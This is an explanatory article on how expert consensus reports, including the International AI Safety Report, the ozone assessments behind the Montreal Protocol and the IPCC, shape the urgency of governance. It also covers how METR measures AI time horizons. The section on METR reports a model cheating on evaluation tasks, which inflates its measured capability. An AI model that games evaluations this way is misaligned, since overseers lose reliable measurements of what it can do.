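# Scientific consensus assessments of frontier AI capabilities and their effect on the urgency of governance

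## What a scientific consensus assessment is

A scientific consensus assessment is a report in which a recognised group of experts jointly states what they know about a question, how confident they are, and where they disagree. Most experience with such reports comes from environmental policy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces the best-known series. Between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, expert groups completed two or three international assessments a year on climate change, ozone depletion and acid rain (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, 2006). Artificial intelligence has had a comparable assessment since January 2025, when the first *International AI Safety Report* was published.

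Governments support these reports partly in the hope that officials and voters will find it harder to delay acting on a danger once experts give a shared description of it. Whether that happens, and whether it could happen for the most capable AI systems, depends on some distinctions that people often miss when they talk about "what the experts say."

Clark and colleagues define an assessment broadly, as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form useful for decisions. They call an effort formal if an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. The requirement that it be public excludes confidential advice to a minister. A consensus assessment is narrower because its writers must also agree on a joint text, though not on everything in it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance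 from more than 100 experts. They note that contributors differ on some points and that the text may not match the views of any one of them. A clear account of a disagreement also counts as a finding, such as their report that some economists expect new work to offset job losses while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly.

### One claim in four forms

Experts also communicate through surveys, open letters and tests of particular AI systems. The table expresses one claim, that AI systems help people attack computer networks, in each of these forms and as a consensus assessment. The first three entries are invented examples, and the last summarizes a real assessment.

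| Form | How the claim appears | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey (invented) | 81% of 300 security researchers agree that AI systems give attackers substantial help. | How opinion divides |
| Open letter (invented) | AI systems are helping criminals break into networks, and governments must require testing before release. Signed by 500 engineers. | What the signatories want |
| Test of a single model (invented) | Model X, with standard tools and six hours, found 14 of 20 flaws that the testers had planted. | What one system did in one set-up |
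| Consensus assessment (Bengio and colleagues) | AI systems can find software flaws and write malicious code. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. Criminal and state-associated groups use AI in their operations. Whether attackers or defenders will gain more is uncertain. | Which parts are well supported and which are open |

A survey leaves out the reasons behind the opinions. The signatories of a letter choose themselves, so the list of names doesn't show how many of their colleagues declined to sign. A careful, repeatable test may still cover only one system under one scoring rule. Government AI safety institutes do much of this testing. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that such evaluations were central to the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes, none of which had regulatory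 powers.

An assessment draws on the other forms. The 77% figure, for example, comes from a single competition. Bengio and colleagues present it alongside evidence of real attacks and acknowledge that nobody yet knows which side will benefit more, so a reader can judge how strong the evidence is. The drawbacks are that an assessment takes time to produce and its wording must be acceptable to a great many reviewers.

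### Frontier AI and the measurement of what it can do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, whether or not their developers have released them. A general-purpose system can write, program and answer questions, unlike one that only plays chess. The passage Araujo and colleagues quote from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, also defines the frontier relative to the most advanced models of the day. It includes highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed those models, and some specialised systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

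A capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, such as which tools it has and how many attempts it gets. A capability does not necessarily lead to harm. A system that finds flaws in software is as useful to a company that repairs them as to a thief who exploits them, so evidence of the capability is only part of what is needed to judge the risk.

Testers usually measure capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release often overstate a system's practical usefulness because the tests miss much of the complexity of real work.

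Debates about how fast AI is advancing frequently cite the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed the version in common use. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff measure how long skilled people take on tasks drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and run AI systems on the same tasks. For each system, they then fit a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the system runs. A system with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

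The choice of success rate matters a great deal. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate *p* as

$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. At *p* = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is simply *h*. At *p* = 0.8 the bracket equals one quarter. Take a system with *h* = 12 hours. If *β* is 1, its 80% horizon is 3 hours. If the curve is shallower, with *β* at 0.6, the 80% horizon drops to about 71 minutes.

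The second case is close to a real one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026, lists these values for two models from February 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |

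Claude is well ahead at a 50% success rate, and Gemini is at 80%. The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is secure, but anyone who reports only one column is choosing for the reader which success rate matters. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, shortly before that edition went to press, and Metavert lists it at 49 minutes for 80% success and 4.9 hours for 50%. Both figures can be right, but a minister who hears "half an hour" will form a quite different idea of how close the technology is to doing a day's work than one who hears "five hours".

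The choice of tasks and the way cheating is scored also affect the measured time horizon. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tasks, and METR (2026) put its 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

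Outsiders cannot test some frontier systems. According to Metavert, METR judged that in February and March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, while the companies' internal models probably reached 16 hours or more. The gap was proportionally wider at 80%, with horizons of about an hour and a half for public models and three to four hours for internal ones. By these estimates, experts who looked only at public models would have understated what the most advanced systems could do.

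### The evidence dilemma and the three parts of urgency

The 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 on METR's current fit, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. If that pace holds, a government that waits one year for better evidence will face systems with a horizon roughly seven times as long.

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting before the evidence is clear may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but conclusive evidence may arrive too late to protect anyone. The dilemma is most acute where capabilities change quickly and knowledge of their effects accumulates slowly. Assessments lag too, because each has an evidence cut-off, the date after which its writers stop considering new findings. The February 2026 edition draws on research from before December 2025.

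An assessment can ease the dilemma by giving officials the scattered evidence sooner and better organized than if they had assembled it themselves. It could also make things worse if governments use the next edition as a reason to delay action. The outcome depends on how the report affects governance urgency, meaning how severe and how near decision-makers or the public think a risk is, and how high they rank it for action.

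People often rate the same danger differently on severity, nearness and priority. A legislator may believe that AI-assisted cyberattacks could shut down hospitals (severity) but expect none for twenty years (nearness). Another may expect such attacks next winter and still put housing first (priority). A poll that shows rising "concern" about AI may measure only severity. If the experts conclude that a danger is milder or further off than the newspapers suggest, their assessment should lower urgency.

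An assessment can also matter a good deal without affecting urgency. The US National Academies' *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions* lists six things that past assessments have done for decision-makers. Only one is showing that an issue is serious or urgent enough for the agenda. The others include settling disputed scientific questions, linking possible actions to their consequences, and finding technical solutions to a problem that everyone already acknowledges. It adds that when an issue is new to politics, getting it onto the agenda may be all an assessment can achieve.

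### Two routes from a report to a decision

One way a consensus assessment can affect policy is by changing public opinion. Hearing that experts agree on a claim raises people's perceived consensus, which is the share of experts they believe agree on it. They then become more inclined to accept the claim and worry about it, which gives politicians more support for acting. Psychologists call a version of this chain the gateway belief model.

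Any step in this chain can fail, and for an assessment the first step is weaker than it looks. Perceived consensus is a belief about what proportion of experts agree, and assessments seldom include that figure. Bengio and colleagues give findings and uncertainties about cyberattacks in their summary, but no percentage of experts who agree. A journalist or campaigner has to turn the joint text into the claim that "most experts agree", which would be easier to do with survey results.

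The other route is to influence officials, negotiators and firms directly, without necessarily changing public opinion. Much of this influence may happen before publication. Clark and colleagues first expected the content of reports to explain why some assessments had more influence than others. They came to think that in almost every case influence depended instead on the process around the report, in which scientists, officials and interested parties argued over the evidence and learned from one another. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report*, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed it, so these advisers and reviewers knew the findings before the press did.

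In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI that would both raise public awareness and provide expertise to policymakers. They expected the commission to face a shortage of research on advanced AI and attempts to politicise its work.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Research on environmental assessments suggests why some reports have an effect through these routes and others do not. Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argued that scientific information is more likely to lead to action when its producers strengthen three qualities at once. *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on warning the public of eruptions, reports that this work drew on more than 30 case studies. Clark and colleagues use the same three qualities in the opening chapter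 of the 2006 volume edited by Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson.

*Credibility* means that users believe the science is sound. *Salience* means that they find it relevant to a decision they face. *Legitimacy* means that they think the process was fair and took account of the concerns of people with a stake in the result.

All three depend on users' judgement, so the same report can score high with one audience and low with another. Some farmers in Zimbabwe planted according to global El Niño forecasts and others ignored them. Global assessments of climate and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in developed countries. Governments may also suspect that rivals will use information to gain an advantage, and they will then discount even sound science if they had no part in producing it.

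The conditions can also conflict. Company researchers know unreleased AI systems better than anyone, and their help can make an assessment more credible but may also reduce its legitimacy. Araujo and colleagues report a similar criticism of the safety institutes, whose closeness to industry has been productive but might affect their impartiality.

Clark and colleagues say that they set out to explore propositions, not to test hypotheses. They report that sufficient levels of all three qualities appear necessary for influence but don't guarantee it. The account also risks circular reasoning, because an analyst who already knows that a report succeeded will easily find that its users thought it relevant and fair. Evidence of those judgements from before the outcome is much more valuable.

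### Telling influence from coincidence

An assessment has influence if governments, firms or the public think or act differently than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so for ozone, climate, biology and AI, the practical alternative is to examine timing and documents and look for other explanations.

A policy change can be attributed to an assessment only if it came afterward, so a law whose text was complete before the experts met doesn't count. Officials may learn the findings while the experts are still drafting, so the relevant date can be the first meeting or the first circulated draft instead of publication.

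Documents give firmer evidence of an assessment's influence. Statutes, treaty records, ministers' speeches and company policies sometimes cite an assessment by name, and the strongest evidence is a document that adopts a specific finding or definition from it. A citation alone may not show influence, since politicians also cite experts to defend decisions they have already made. An assessment can also have influence without being cited, particularly when it works through public opinion. In that case, the evidence to look for is a shift in opinion between the report and the decision.

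The hardest part of judging an assessment's effect on policy is ruling out other causes. Disasters, elections, new technical fixes and commercial interests also change policy, often at about the same time. The National Academies committee credits a 1985 meeting of climate scientists in Villach, Austria, with a decisive influence on the policy debate, because the resulting report showed how serious climate change was. Wendy Torrance, who studied the same episode for the 2006 volume, asked why this assessment transformed the issue when earlier ones had not, and attributed the difference largely to the political context. If Torrance is right, a similar report a few years earlier might have had little effect. For AI, the obvious alternative cause is the technology itself. A new model that can break into a bank's computers would alarm a finance minister with or without a report.

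## The ozone assessments and the Montreal Protocol

Ozone depletion is probably the environmental problem where consensus assessments have the best claim to have changed policy. Ho and colleagues list the UN Environment Programme's Scientific Assessment Panel, which reports on the ozone layer, among the existing bodies that resemble their proposed Commission on Frontier AI. The panel serves the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has ratified and which has ended nearly all use of the chemicals it restricts. It is harder to determine how much the assessments contributed to that success.

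### The CFC hypothesis and the rival reports

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would damage the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

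$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$
$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so a little CFC can destroy a lot of ozone. Nobody had observed any loss at the time. The claim was a forecast about the coming decades, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on this forecast.

Estimates of the eventual ozone loss changed considerably. Panels of the US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 16% in 1979, 5 to 9% in March 1982 and 2 to 4% in February 1984. Robert Watson, the NASA chemist who later chaired the international assessment, counted at least six or seven reports from American, British, European and UN organisations within about two years around 1980. In a 1995 conversation published as *Interview with Robert Watson* (Grundmann, 2015), he recalled that industry and others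 dwelt on the differences between these reports and paid less attention to what they had in common.

CFC emissions were flat in the early 1980s because of a recession, but some people thought the market had matured. The Reagan administration had little interest in the issue, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was split over how serious it was. Manufacturers saw low forecasts and no political will, so they stopped their research on substitutes, and Watson thought this had possibly lost a decade. Assessments can lower urgency, and the falling estimates did so at a bad time. In October 1984, eight months after the estimate of 2 to 4%, a British group led by Joe Farman detected a 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica in the southern spring. The first figure is a long-run global average and the second covers one region in one season, but no model had predicted anything like the Antarctic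 loss.

### One joint assessment

Watson responded to the rival reports by bringing their writers together. Adrian Tuck, a British government scientist, told him he couldn't join a NASA programme but could join one run by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), as Watson then suggested. The first joint report, in 1981, was therefore published under WMO's name with NASA's support. By 1985 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the German science ministry and the British environment department had also become sponsors. The sponsors could suggest writers and reviewers but did not choose them, and they could not censor the text. Watson said a typical assessment was the work of one or two hundred scientists, with another hundred or so as reviewers.

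The result was *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, three volumes that reached governments in early 1986. The contributing scientists still disagreed about how losses would vary by latitude and season, but Watson said that once they compared their work, some of the differences "almost seemed to disappear". In every model, adding chlorine reduced ozone at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. Measurements had shown that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs quickly, so the problem was long-term. Researchers had also found ClO, the intermediate product in the reactions above, in the stratosphere. If CFC releases stayed at their 1980 rate, the models projected an eventual global ozone loss of up to about 9%.

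The environmental policy scholar Edward Parson makes the fullest argument that this joint report mattered, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history drawing on interviews and archives. Parson argues that authoritative assessments gave scientific claims a power to change behaviour that they lacked on their own, however well known and verified. Specialists already knew most of what the 1985 assessment contained. Before it appeared, delegates who wanted weak controls could cite whichever national report suited them. Afterwards, anyone defending unlimited growth in CFCs had to contradict a text that scientists from their own country had probably helped to write. Negotiators now had one set of numbers and could argue about how far and how fast to cut.

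Watson gave much the same reason for wanting an international text. Without one, he said, the Americans and other governments would each have taken their own position on the science and never agreed. Cash and colleagues call this legitimacy, and the Tuck episode shows how little a sponsor sometimes has to do to gain it.

The timing of the American industry's change of position fits Parson's argument. Its lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, dropped its opposition to international controls and accepted limits on the growth of CFC production in September 1986, several months after the assessment came out and a year before the treaty.

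The size of the cut came from bargaining, however, not from the shared numbers. No calculation in the three volumes yields the 50% that governments agreed on. As chair, Watson avoided taking a public position on regulation, because he thought nobody would trust the answers otherwise. When Senator John Chafee asked him directly at a hearing, he suggested a global freeze and a cut of about 20%, and he later acknowledged that this was not a purely scientific judgement. The US government opened the negotiations by asking to nearly eliminate CFCs in the long run, and the European Community wanted much less. The treaty that governments adopted on 16 September 1987 fell in between. It froze CFC consumption in industrial countries at 1986 levels from 1989 and required them to halve it by the end of the 1990s.

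### Other explanations for the treaty

The ozone hole could not have prompted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty without controls, because governments signed it in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper on the hole appeared in *Nature*. The hole could have prompted the Montreal Protocol, as most people who remember the episode would say. It was famous by 1987, but scientists still had three competing explanations for it. An aircraft campaign flown from Punta Arenas in Chile left almost all of them in no doubt that chlorine from human activity was to blame, but its results came out only after the Protocol was signed. Benedick (2005), the former chief US ozone negotiator, recalled in testimony to the US Senate that the hole did not fit the depletion models and might have had natural causes.

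According to Watson, the ozone hole was "irrelevant on paper" to the US government, which had already decided to push for a freeze and deep cuts. He urged American officials to frame their position as if there were no hole, because a treaty justified by the hole would have backfired badly if the cause had turned out to be natural. Yet he also showed European politicians satellite images of a hole the size of Antarctica, and he believed it was very important to them, though he called this a personal deduction. Because the Europeans had to change their position the most, the hole may well have made the treaty stricter, even if negotiators kept it out of their formal positions. Negotiating documents seldom show much trace of public alarm, so nobody can measure its effect.

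The availability of substitutes is a weaker explanation for the 1987 protocol. Spray cans could use other propellants, but for refrigeration and several other uses, manufacturers had let their research lapse and had not finished the toxicity tests, which take years. Grundmann suggested to Watson that the substitutes had been known long before and lacked only economies of scale, and Watson replied that he didn't know. Even if Grundmann was right, governments signed before manufacturers had replacements ready to sell in bulk.

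The interests of US producers explain more. American firms had lost most of their domestic spray-can market in 1978, while many European competitors had kept theirs. The American firms also expected further rules at home, because the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984, and the resulting court order gave the agency until late 1987 to decide whether to regulate. A treaty that bound everyone was plainly better for these firms than an American law that bound only them. None of this required a scientific assessment, and the lawsuit began before the 1985 assessment was finished. These interests account for industry's preference for a treaty over a national law, but they account less well for the acceptance of deep cuts, which Benedick says came only after contentious negotiations and late opposition from within the US administration.

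### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont

The closest thing to a before-and-after test came six months later. Three US senators had asked DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, to stop producing them. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive, Richard Heckert, refused, saying the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions.

On 15 March the International Ozone Trends Panel, another NASA-led group of scientists from several countries, released its summary. The panel had re-examined the ground and satellite records, which researchers had disputed for years. Rowland, a member, helped ensure that it examined losses by latitude and season. A global annual average would have hidden much of the pattern. The panel found that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986, with larger losses in winter. It also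 concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

The announcement came only twenty days after Heckert's refusal. The treaty, the ozone hole, the lawsuit and the state of research on substitutes were practically the same on both dates, so none of them can explain the reversal alone. They did make it cheaper for DuPont, because the Protocol was about to shrink the market anyway and the company had resumed its work on replacements. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

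It is also hard to isolate the effect of consensus itself. Parson claims that the 1985 assessment lent authority to what specialists already knew. The Trends Panel, by contrast, produced a new result, a measured loss over populated regions, and DuPont may have responded to that result rather than to the number of experts behind it. But earlier claims of a measured loss had only led to more argument. Watson attributed the change to the process, which forced everyone to look at the same data at the same time, and he put agreement among scientists afterwards at about 95%. A DuPont scientist had also sat on the panel, so the company would have struggled to dismiss its findings as the work of outsiders.

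### A treaty that schedules its own revision

The Protocol's drafters expected the science to change. Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, based on scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels before each review. The title page of WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2002) cites this article as the reason for the report.

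The reviews also matter because the parties can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered by the treaty through an "adjustment", which binds every member without a new round of ratification. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which each country must ratify. An ozone assessment therefore arrives on a known date, before a meeting that can act on it.

| Meeting | Preceding assessment | Main change for industrial countries |
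|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 1985 | CFCs frozen, then halved by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | 1988 and 1989 | CFCs ended by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1991 | CFCs ended by 1996; first limits on HCFCs, a transitional substitute |
| Vienna, 1995 | 1994 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide, ended by 2010 |

NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, says in *WMO/UNEP Scientific Assessments of Ozone Depletion* that the assessments guided policymakers as they strengthened the treaty. NOAA co-sponsors the assessments and helps to write them, so its account isn't independent. The order of events in the table would also look the same if governments had simply tightened the rules as substitutes came onto the market.

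Parson's answer to that objection depends on a separate group of experts. NOAA lists two companions to the science report, one on environmental and health effects and one on the technology and economics of reducing emissions. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) now writes the second. For each use of a chemical, it assesses what could replace the chemical, how soon and at what cost. Many of the people who do this work are engineers from the companies that make or use the chemicals. In 1989 the first technology panel judged that industrial users could do without roughly 95% of the controlled CFCs by 2000, a far deeper cut than the treaty then required.

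In Parson's account, a tighter limit gave firms a reason to look for alternatives, the panel's engineers pooled what the firms had found, and the next technology report could show governments that a still tighter limit was practical. World use of the chemicals fell by nearly 95% within ten years, faster than the boldest forecasts. If Parson is right, the substitutes were partly a product of the assessment process and should not be treated purely as a rival explanation. The process depends on companies telling the panel what they know, which they have more reason to do when a strict limit is coming and they hope to sell the replacement.

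Opinions differ on whether the cycle was fast enough. Watson thought the match between science and policy "wasn't bad", though with hindsight he would have taken each step a few years earlier. He said Rowland found the whole process very slow. The reports also take a long time to produce. For the 2026 edition, due on 31 December, NOAA's timetable let the writers cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June. That seven-month lag matters little because the chemicals stay in the air for decades.

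### The latest findings

The latest full assessment, the tenth, dates from 2022, and the next is due at the end of 2026. UNEP's *Scientific assessment ozone layer depletion 2022* (2022) reports that the assessment confirmed the phase-out of nearly 99% of the banned substances. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the assessment projects that under current policies ozone will return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, in 2045 over the Arctic and in about 2066 over the Antarctic. The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributed to an unusually strong polar vortex, and NOAA and NASA scientists still expect recovery later this century.

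The 2022 assessment also revealed a flaw in the Protocol, which exempts chemicals used as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. It showed that emissions of some feedstock CFCs were larger than expected (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the material would escape. According to the magazine article *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026), the study found that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, that about 3.6% now escapes, and that at current rates this would delay recovery at mid-latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. This implies recovery around 2066 without the delay, well after the 2040 that the assessment gives for most of the world, so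 the two presumably measure recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

A finding does not always lead to a new limit, even in a treaty built around assessments. When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, the science and technology panels showed them that the air contained more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions could account for. The parties encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily and asked the scientists for further analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on how to run them.

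## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Governments have a much larger role in the IPCC than they had in the ozone assessments. WMO and UNEP set up the panel in 1988, and its 195 member countries take part in nearly every step except the writing.

This design came out of a struggle over who should control the advice. In *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Pearce and Mahony describe how scientific conferences in the mid-1980s issued strong joint statements on warming, while the advisory group meant to follow them up was small, underfunded and arguably too far from policymakers to have much effect. Parts of the US government wanted oversight of findings that could prove so expensive. According to Hughes's summary in *Governments*, the political scientist Peter Haas considers the panel an attempt by governments to regain control after scientists had pushed climate change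 up the agenda too quickly.

The panel was originally also meant to debate policy responses. Several developing countries objected because they feared that Western dominance of climate science would let the West dictate climate policy. In 1990 governments moved the treaty talks to a separate committee. Since then the panel has followed the rule that its reports should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive.

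### From outline to approval

A full assessment takes five to seven years. Three working groups each write a report, one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on ways to limit warming. A shorter synthesis follows. The seventh assessment is now under way.

Governments begin each assessment cycle by electing a bureau of scientists to lead the work, and they elected the seventh cycle's bureau in July 2023. These elections can be political. Robert Watson, who had earlier run the ozone assessments, lost the IPCC chair in 2002. Hughes gives the two usual explanations, that the Bush administration disliked his advocacy of climate action and that many members thought it was a developing country's turn.

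The next step is scoping, in which the bureau and invited experts draft an outline of each report and governments negotiate over it. According to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*, the experts met in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024 and took their drafts to a plenary in Hangzhou, China, a few months later. Governments agreed on the outlines there and opened nominations for authors, in a session that ended more than 30 hours late (IISD, *IPCC agrees working group report outlines no decision on delivery timeline*). Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, who are unpaid, and the bureau selects them. It made its selections in August 2025.

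IPCC authors assess research published before a cut-off date. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors have to respond to the reviewers' comments, which Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2022) number in the tens of thousands in *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*

Finally, governments meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and any delegation can block a sentence. The authors attend and can resist wording that their chapters don't support. The delegates accept the long chapters as a whole.

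A government that has approved every sentence will find it awkward to dispute the summary later. Parson credited the 1985 ozone report with a similar effect, though there it came from the scientists who took part. But governments also have a reason to weaken inconvenient sentences, because they know the findings may be used against them in negotiations. Some are better able to do this than others. Hughes reports that only half the members regularly send anyone to plenaries and about a quarter are active. She counted the interventions from the floor at a 2010 plenary in Busan, South Korea, and found that ten countries made 64% of them. The United States spoke most often, followed by Switzerland and Saudi Arabia.

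### Calibrated language

The panel's guidance gives authors two scales for expressing how sure they are. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. *Likelihood* is a probability, and authors use it when the evidence allows them to estimate one. The main terms are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
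| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms let readers follow one finding through successive reports. In 2001 the panel judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 it raised this to "very likely". In 2013 it judged it "extremely likely", an additional term meaning a probability of at least 95%, that human influence was the dominant cause. In 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

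Pearce and Mahony note that some critics have asked whether such small increases in certainty justified years of work by thousands of volunteers. The later upgrades could change the mind only of someone who would act at 90% or 95% certainty but not at 66%. Some politicians said they were waiting for more certainty, but it is hard to know how many meant it.

Another problem with the scale is that readers, particularly non-scientists, do not fully understand its terms, according to research cited by Pearce and Mahony. For instance, a "likely" range can leave a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it, which is far too large to ignore when designing a sea wall.

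### Influence on the climate treaties

Shardul Agrawala argued in 1998 that without the panel, neither the UN climate convention of 1992 nor the Kyoto Protocol, with its binding emission limits, would have been possible. As indirect evidence, he pointed to the many lobby groups, funded by the fossil fuel industry, that worked to find weaknesses in the panel's reports. Their work shows that the industry expected the reports to matter, but not that the treaties depended on them.

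Part V of De Pryck and Hulme's edited volume on the panel (2022) brings together much of the research on this question, and several contributors are sceptical. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist think it is far too simple to pair each assessment with a political result, as a popular account does: the 1990 report with the convention, 1995 with Kyoto, 2001 with attention to adaptation, 2007 with the target of limiting warming to 2 °C, and 2013–14 with the Paris Agreement. Reiner Grundmann objects that too many other things influence climate policy to separate cause from effect. Kari De Pryck argues that people have asserted these links more often than they have demonstrated them, and that belief in them is part of the panel's self-image.

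The 2 °C target did not originate with the panel's 2007 report. The European Union had already adopted it in 1996, and the panel has never endorsed any temperature limit. The report may still have helped the target spread from Europe to the rest of the world, which formally adopted it in 2010.

There is better evidence that the panel influenced how the treaties work. Negotiators in the late 1980s needed a way to compare different greenhouse gases, and the panel's 1990 report offered one, the global warming potential. This is the warming caused by a tonne of a gas over a chosen period, divided by the warming caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide. The value depends heavily on the period. The 1990 report gave methane a value of 63 over 20 years, 21 over 100 years and 9 over 500 years, and its scientists offered these periods only as candidates for discussion. Negotiators based the Kyoto Protocol's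 emission limits on the 100-year figures, and Article 5 of the Protocol names the panel as the source of the values. Kyoto might well have happened without the panel, but countries would have needed another unit for counting their emissions.

The 2007 report contained a box showing how far developed countries as a group would have to cut emissions to meet the 2 °C target. At talks in Bali that year, negotiators from different camps used it as a common starting point. Then the scientists who had produced the numbers published a further analysis that also gave figures for developing countries. Critics attacked the figures as unfair, and the box lost its authority. In Bård Lahn's account, in De Pryck and Hulme's volume, the numbers could serve as a common starting point only while everyone could treat them as pure science.

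### The 2018 report and net-zero laws

The Paris Agreement of 2015 committed countries to keeping warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. Governments asked the panel for a special report on the 1.5 °C target only after they had adopted it, and few researchers had studied how to reach it at the time.

In October 2018 the panel reported that holding warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Net zero means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. Most of the scenarios behind these figures relied on carbon dioxide removal technologies that nobody had tried on a large scale.

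Some of the laws that followed have documented links to the report. A week after it came out, British ministers asked their statutory adviser, the Climate Change Committee, whether to tighten Britain's target of cutting emissions by 80% by 2050. The committee recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made that law in June 2019. That November, New Zealand passed a law requiring methane cuts of 24 to 47% by 2050, a range its government took from the report's scenarios.

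The report probably led governments to commit to net zero sooner and settled the date and the numbers, but it did not originate net-zero laws. Sweden had already passed one in 2017, with a target date of 2045. The Paris Agreement had also called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, so its signatories would have had to choose a date eventually. Large climate protests in the spring of 2019 put further pressure on the British government.

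### Rising emissions and a poor fit with the negotiations

Global emissions have continued to rise since 1988, which is the most common evidence against the panel's influence, but they might have risen faster without the reports. The rise does show that whatever urgency the reports created was too weak to outweigh the cost of acting. Whole economies depended on fossil fuels, so that cost was higher than it was for CFCs, which DuPont could give up cheaply.

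Bornmann and colleagues looked for traces of climate research in policy by searching a database of about 800,000 policy documents for mentions of climate change or global warming. They found 10,846 such documents. The yearly number levelled off after 2015, although the number of policy documents overall kept increasing until 2018. Think tanks and intergovernmental organisations published more of the climate documents than their share of the whole database would predict, and governments published fewer. From these patterns, Bornmann and colleagues propose that findings pass from assessments into briefs and plain-language summaries, then into government reports, and finally into legislation. This model is plausible, but document counts cannot show that any particular law came about this way, and the data largely leave out mainland China.

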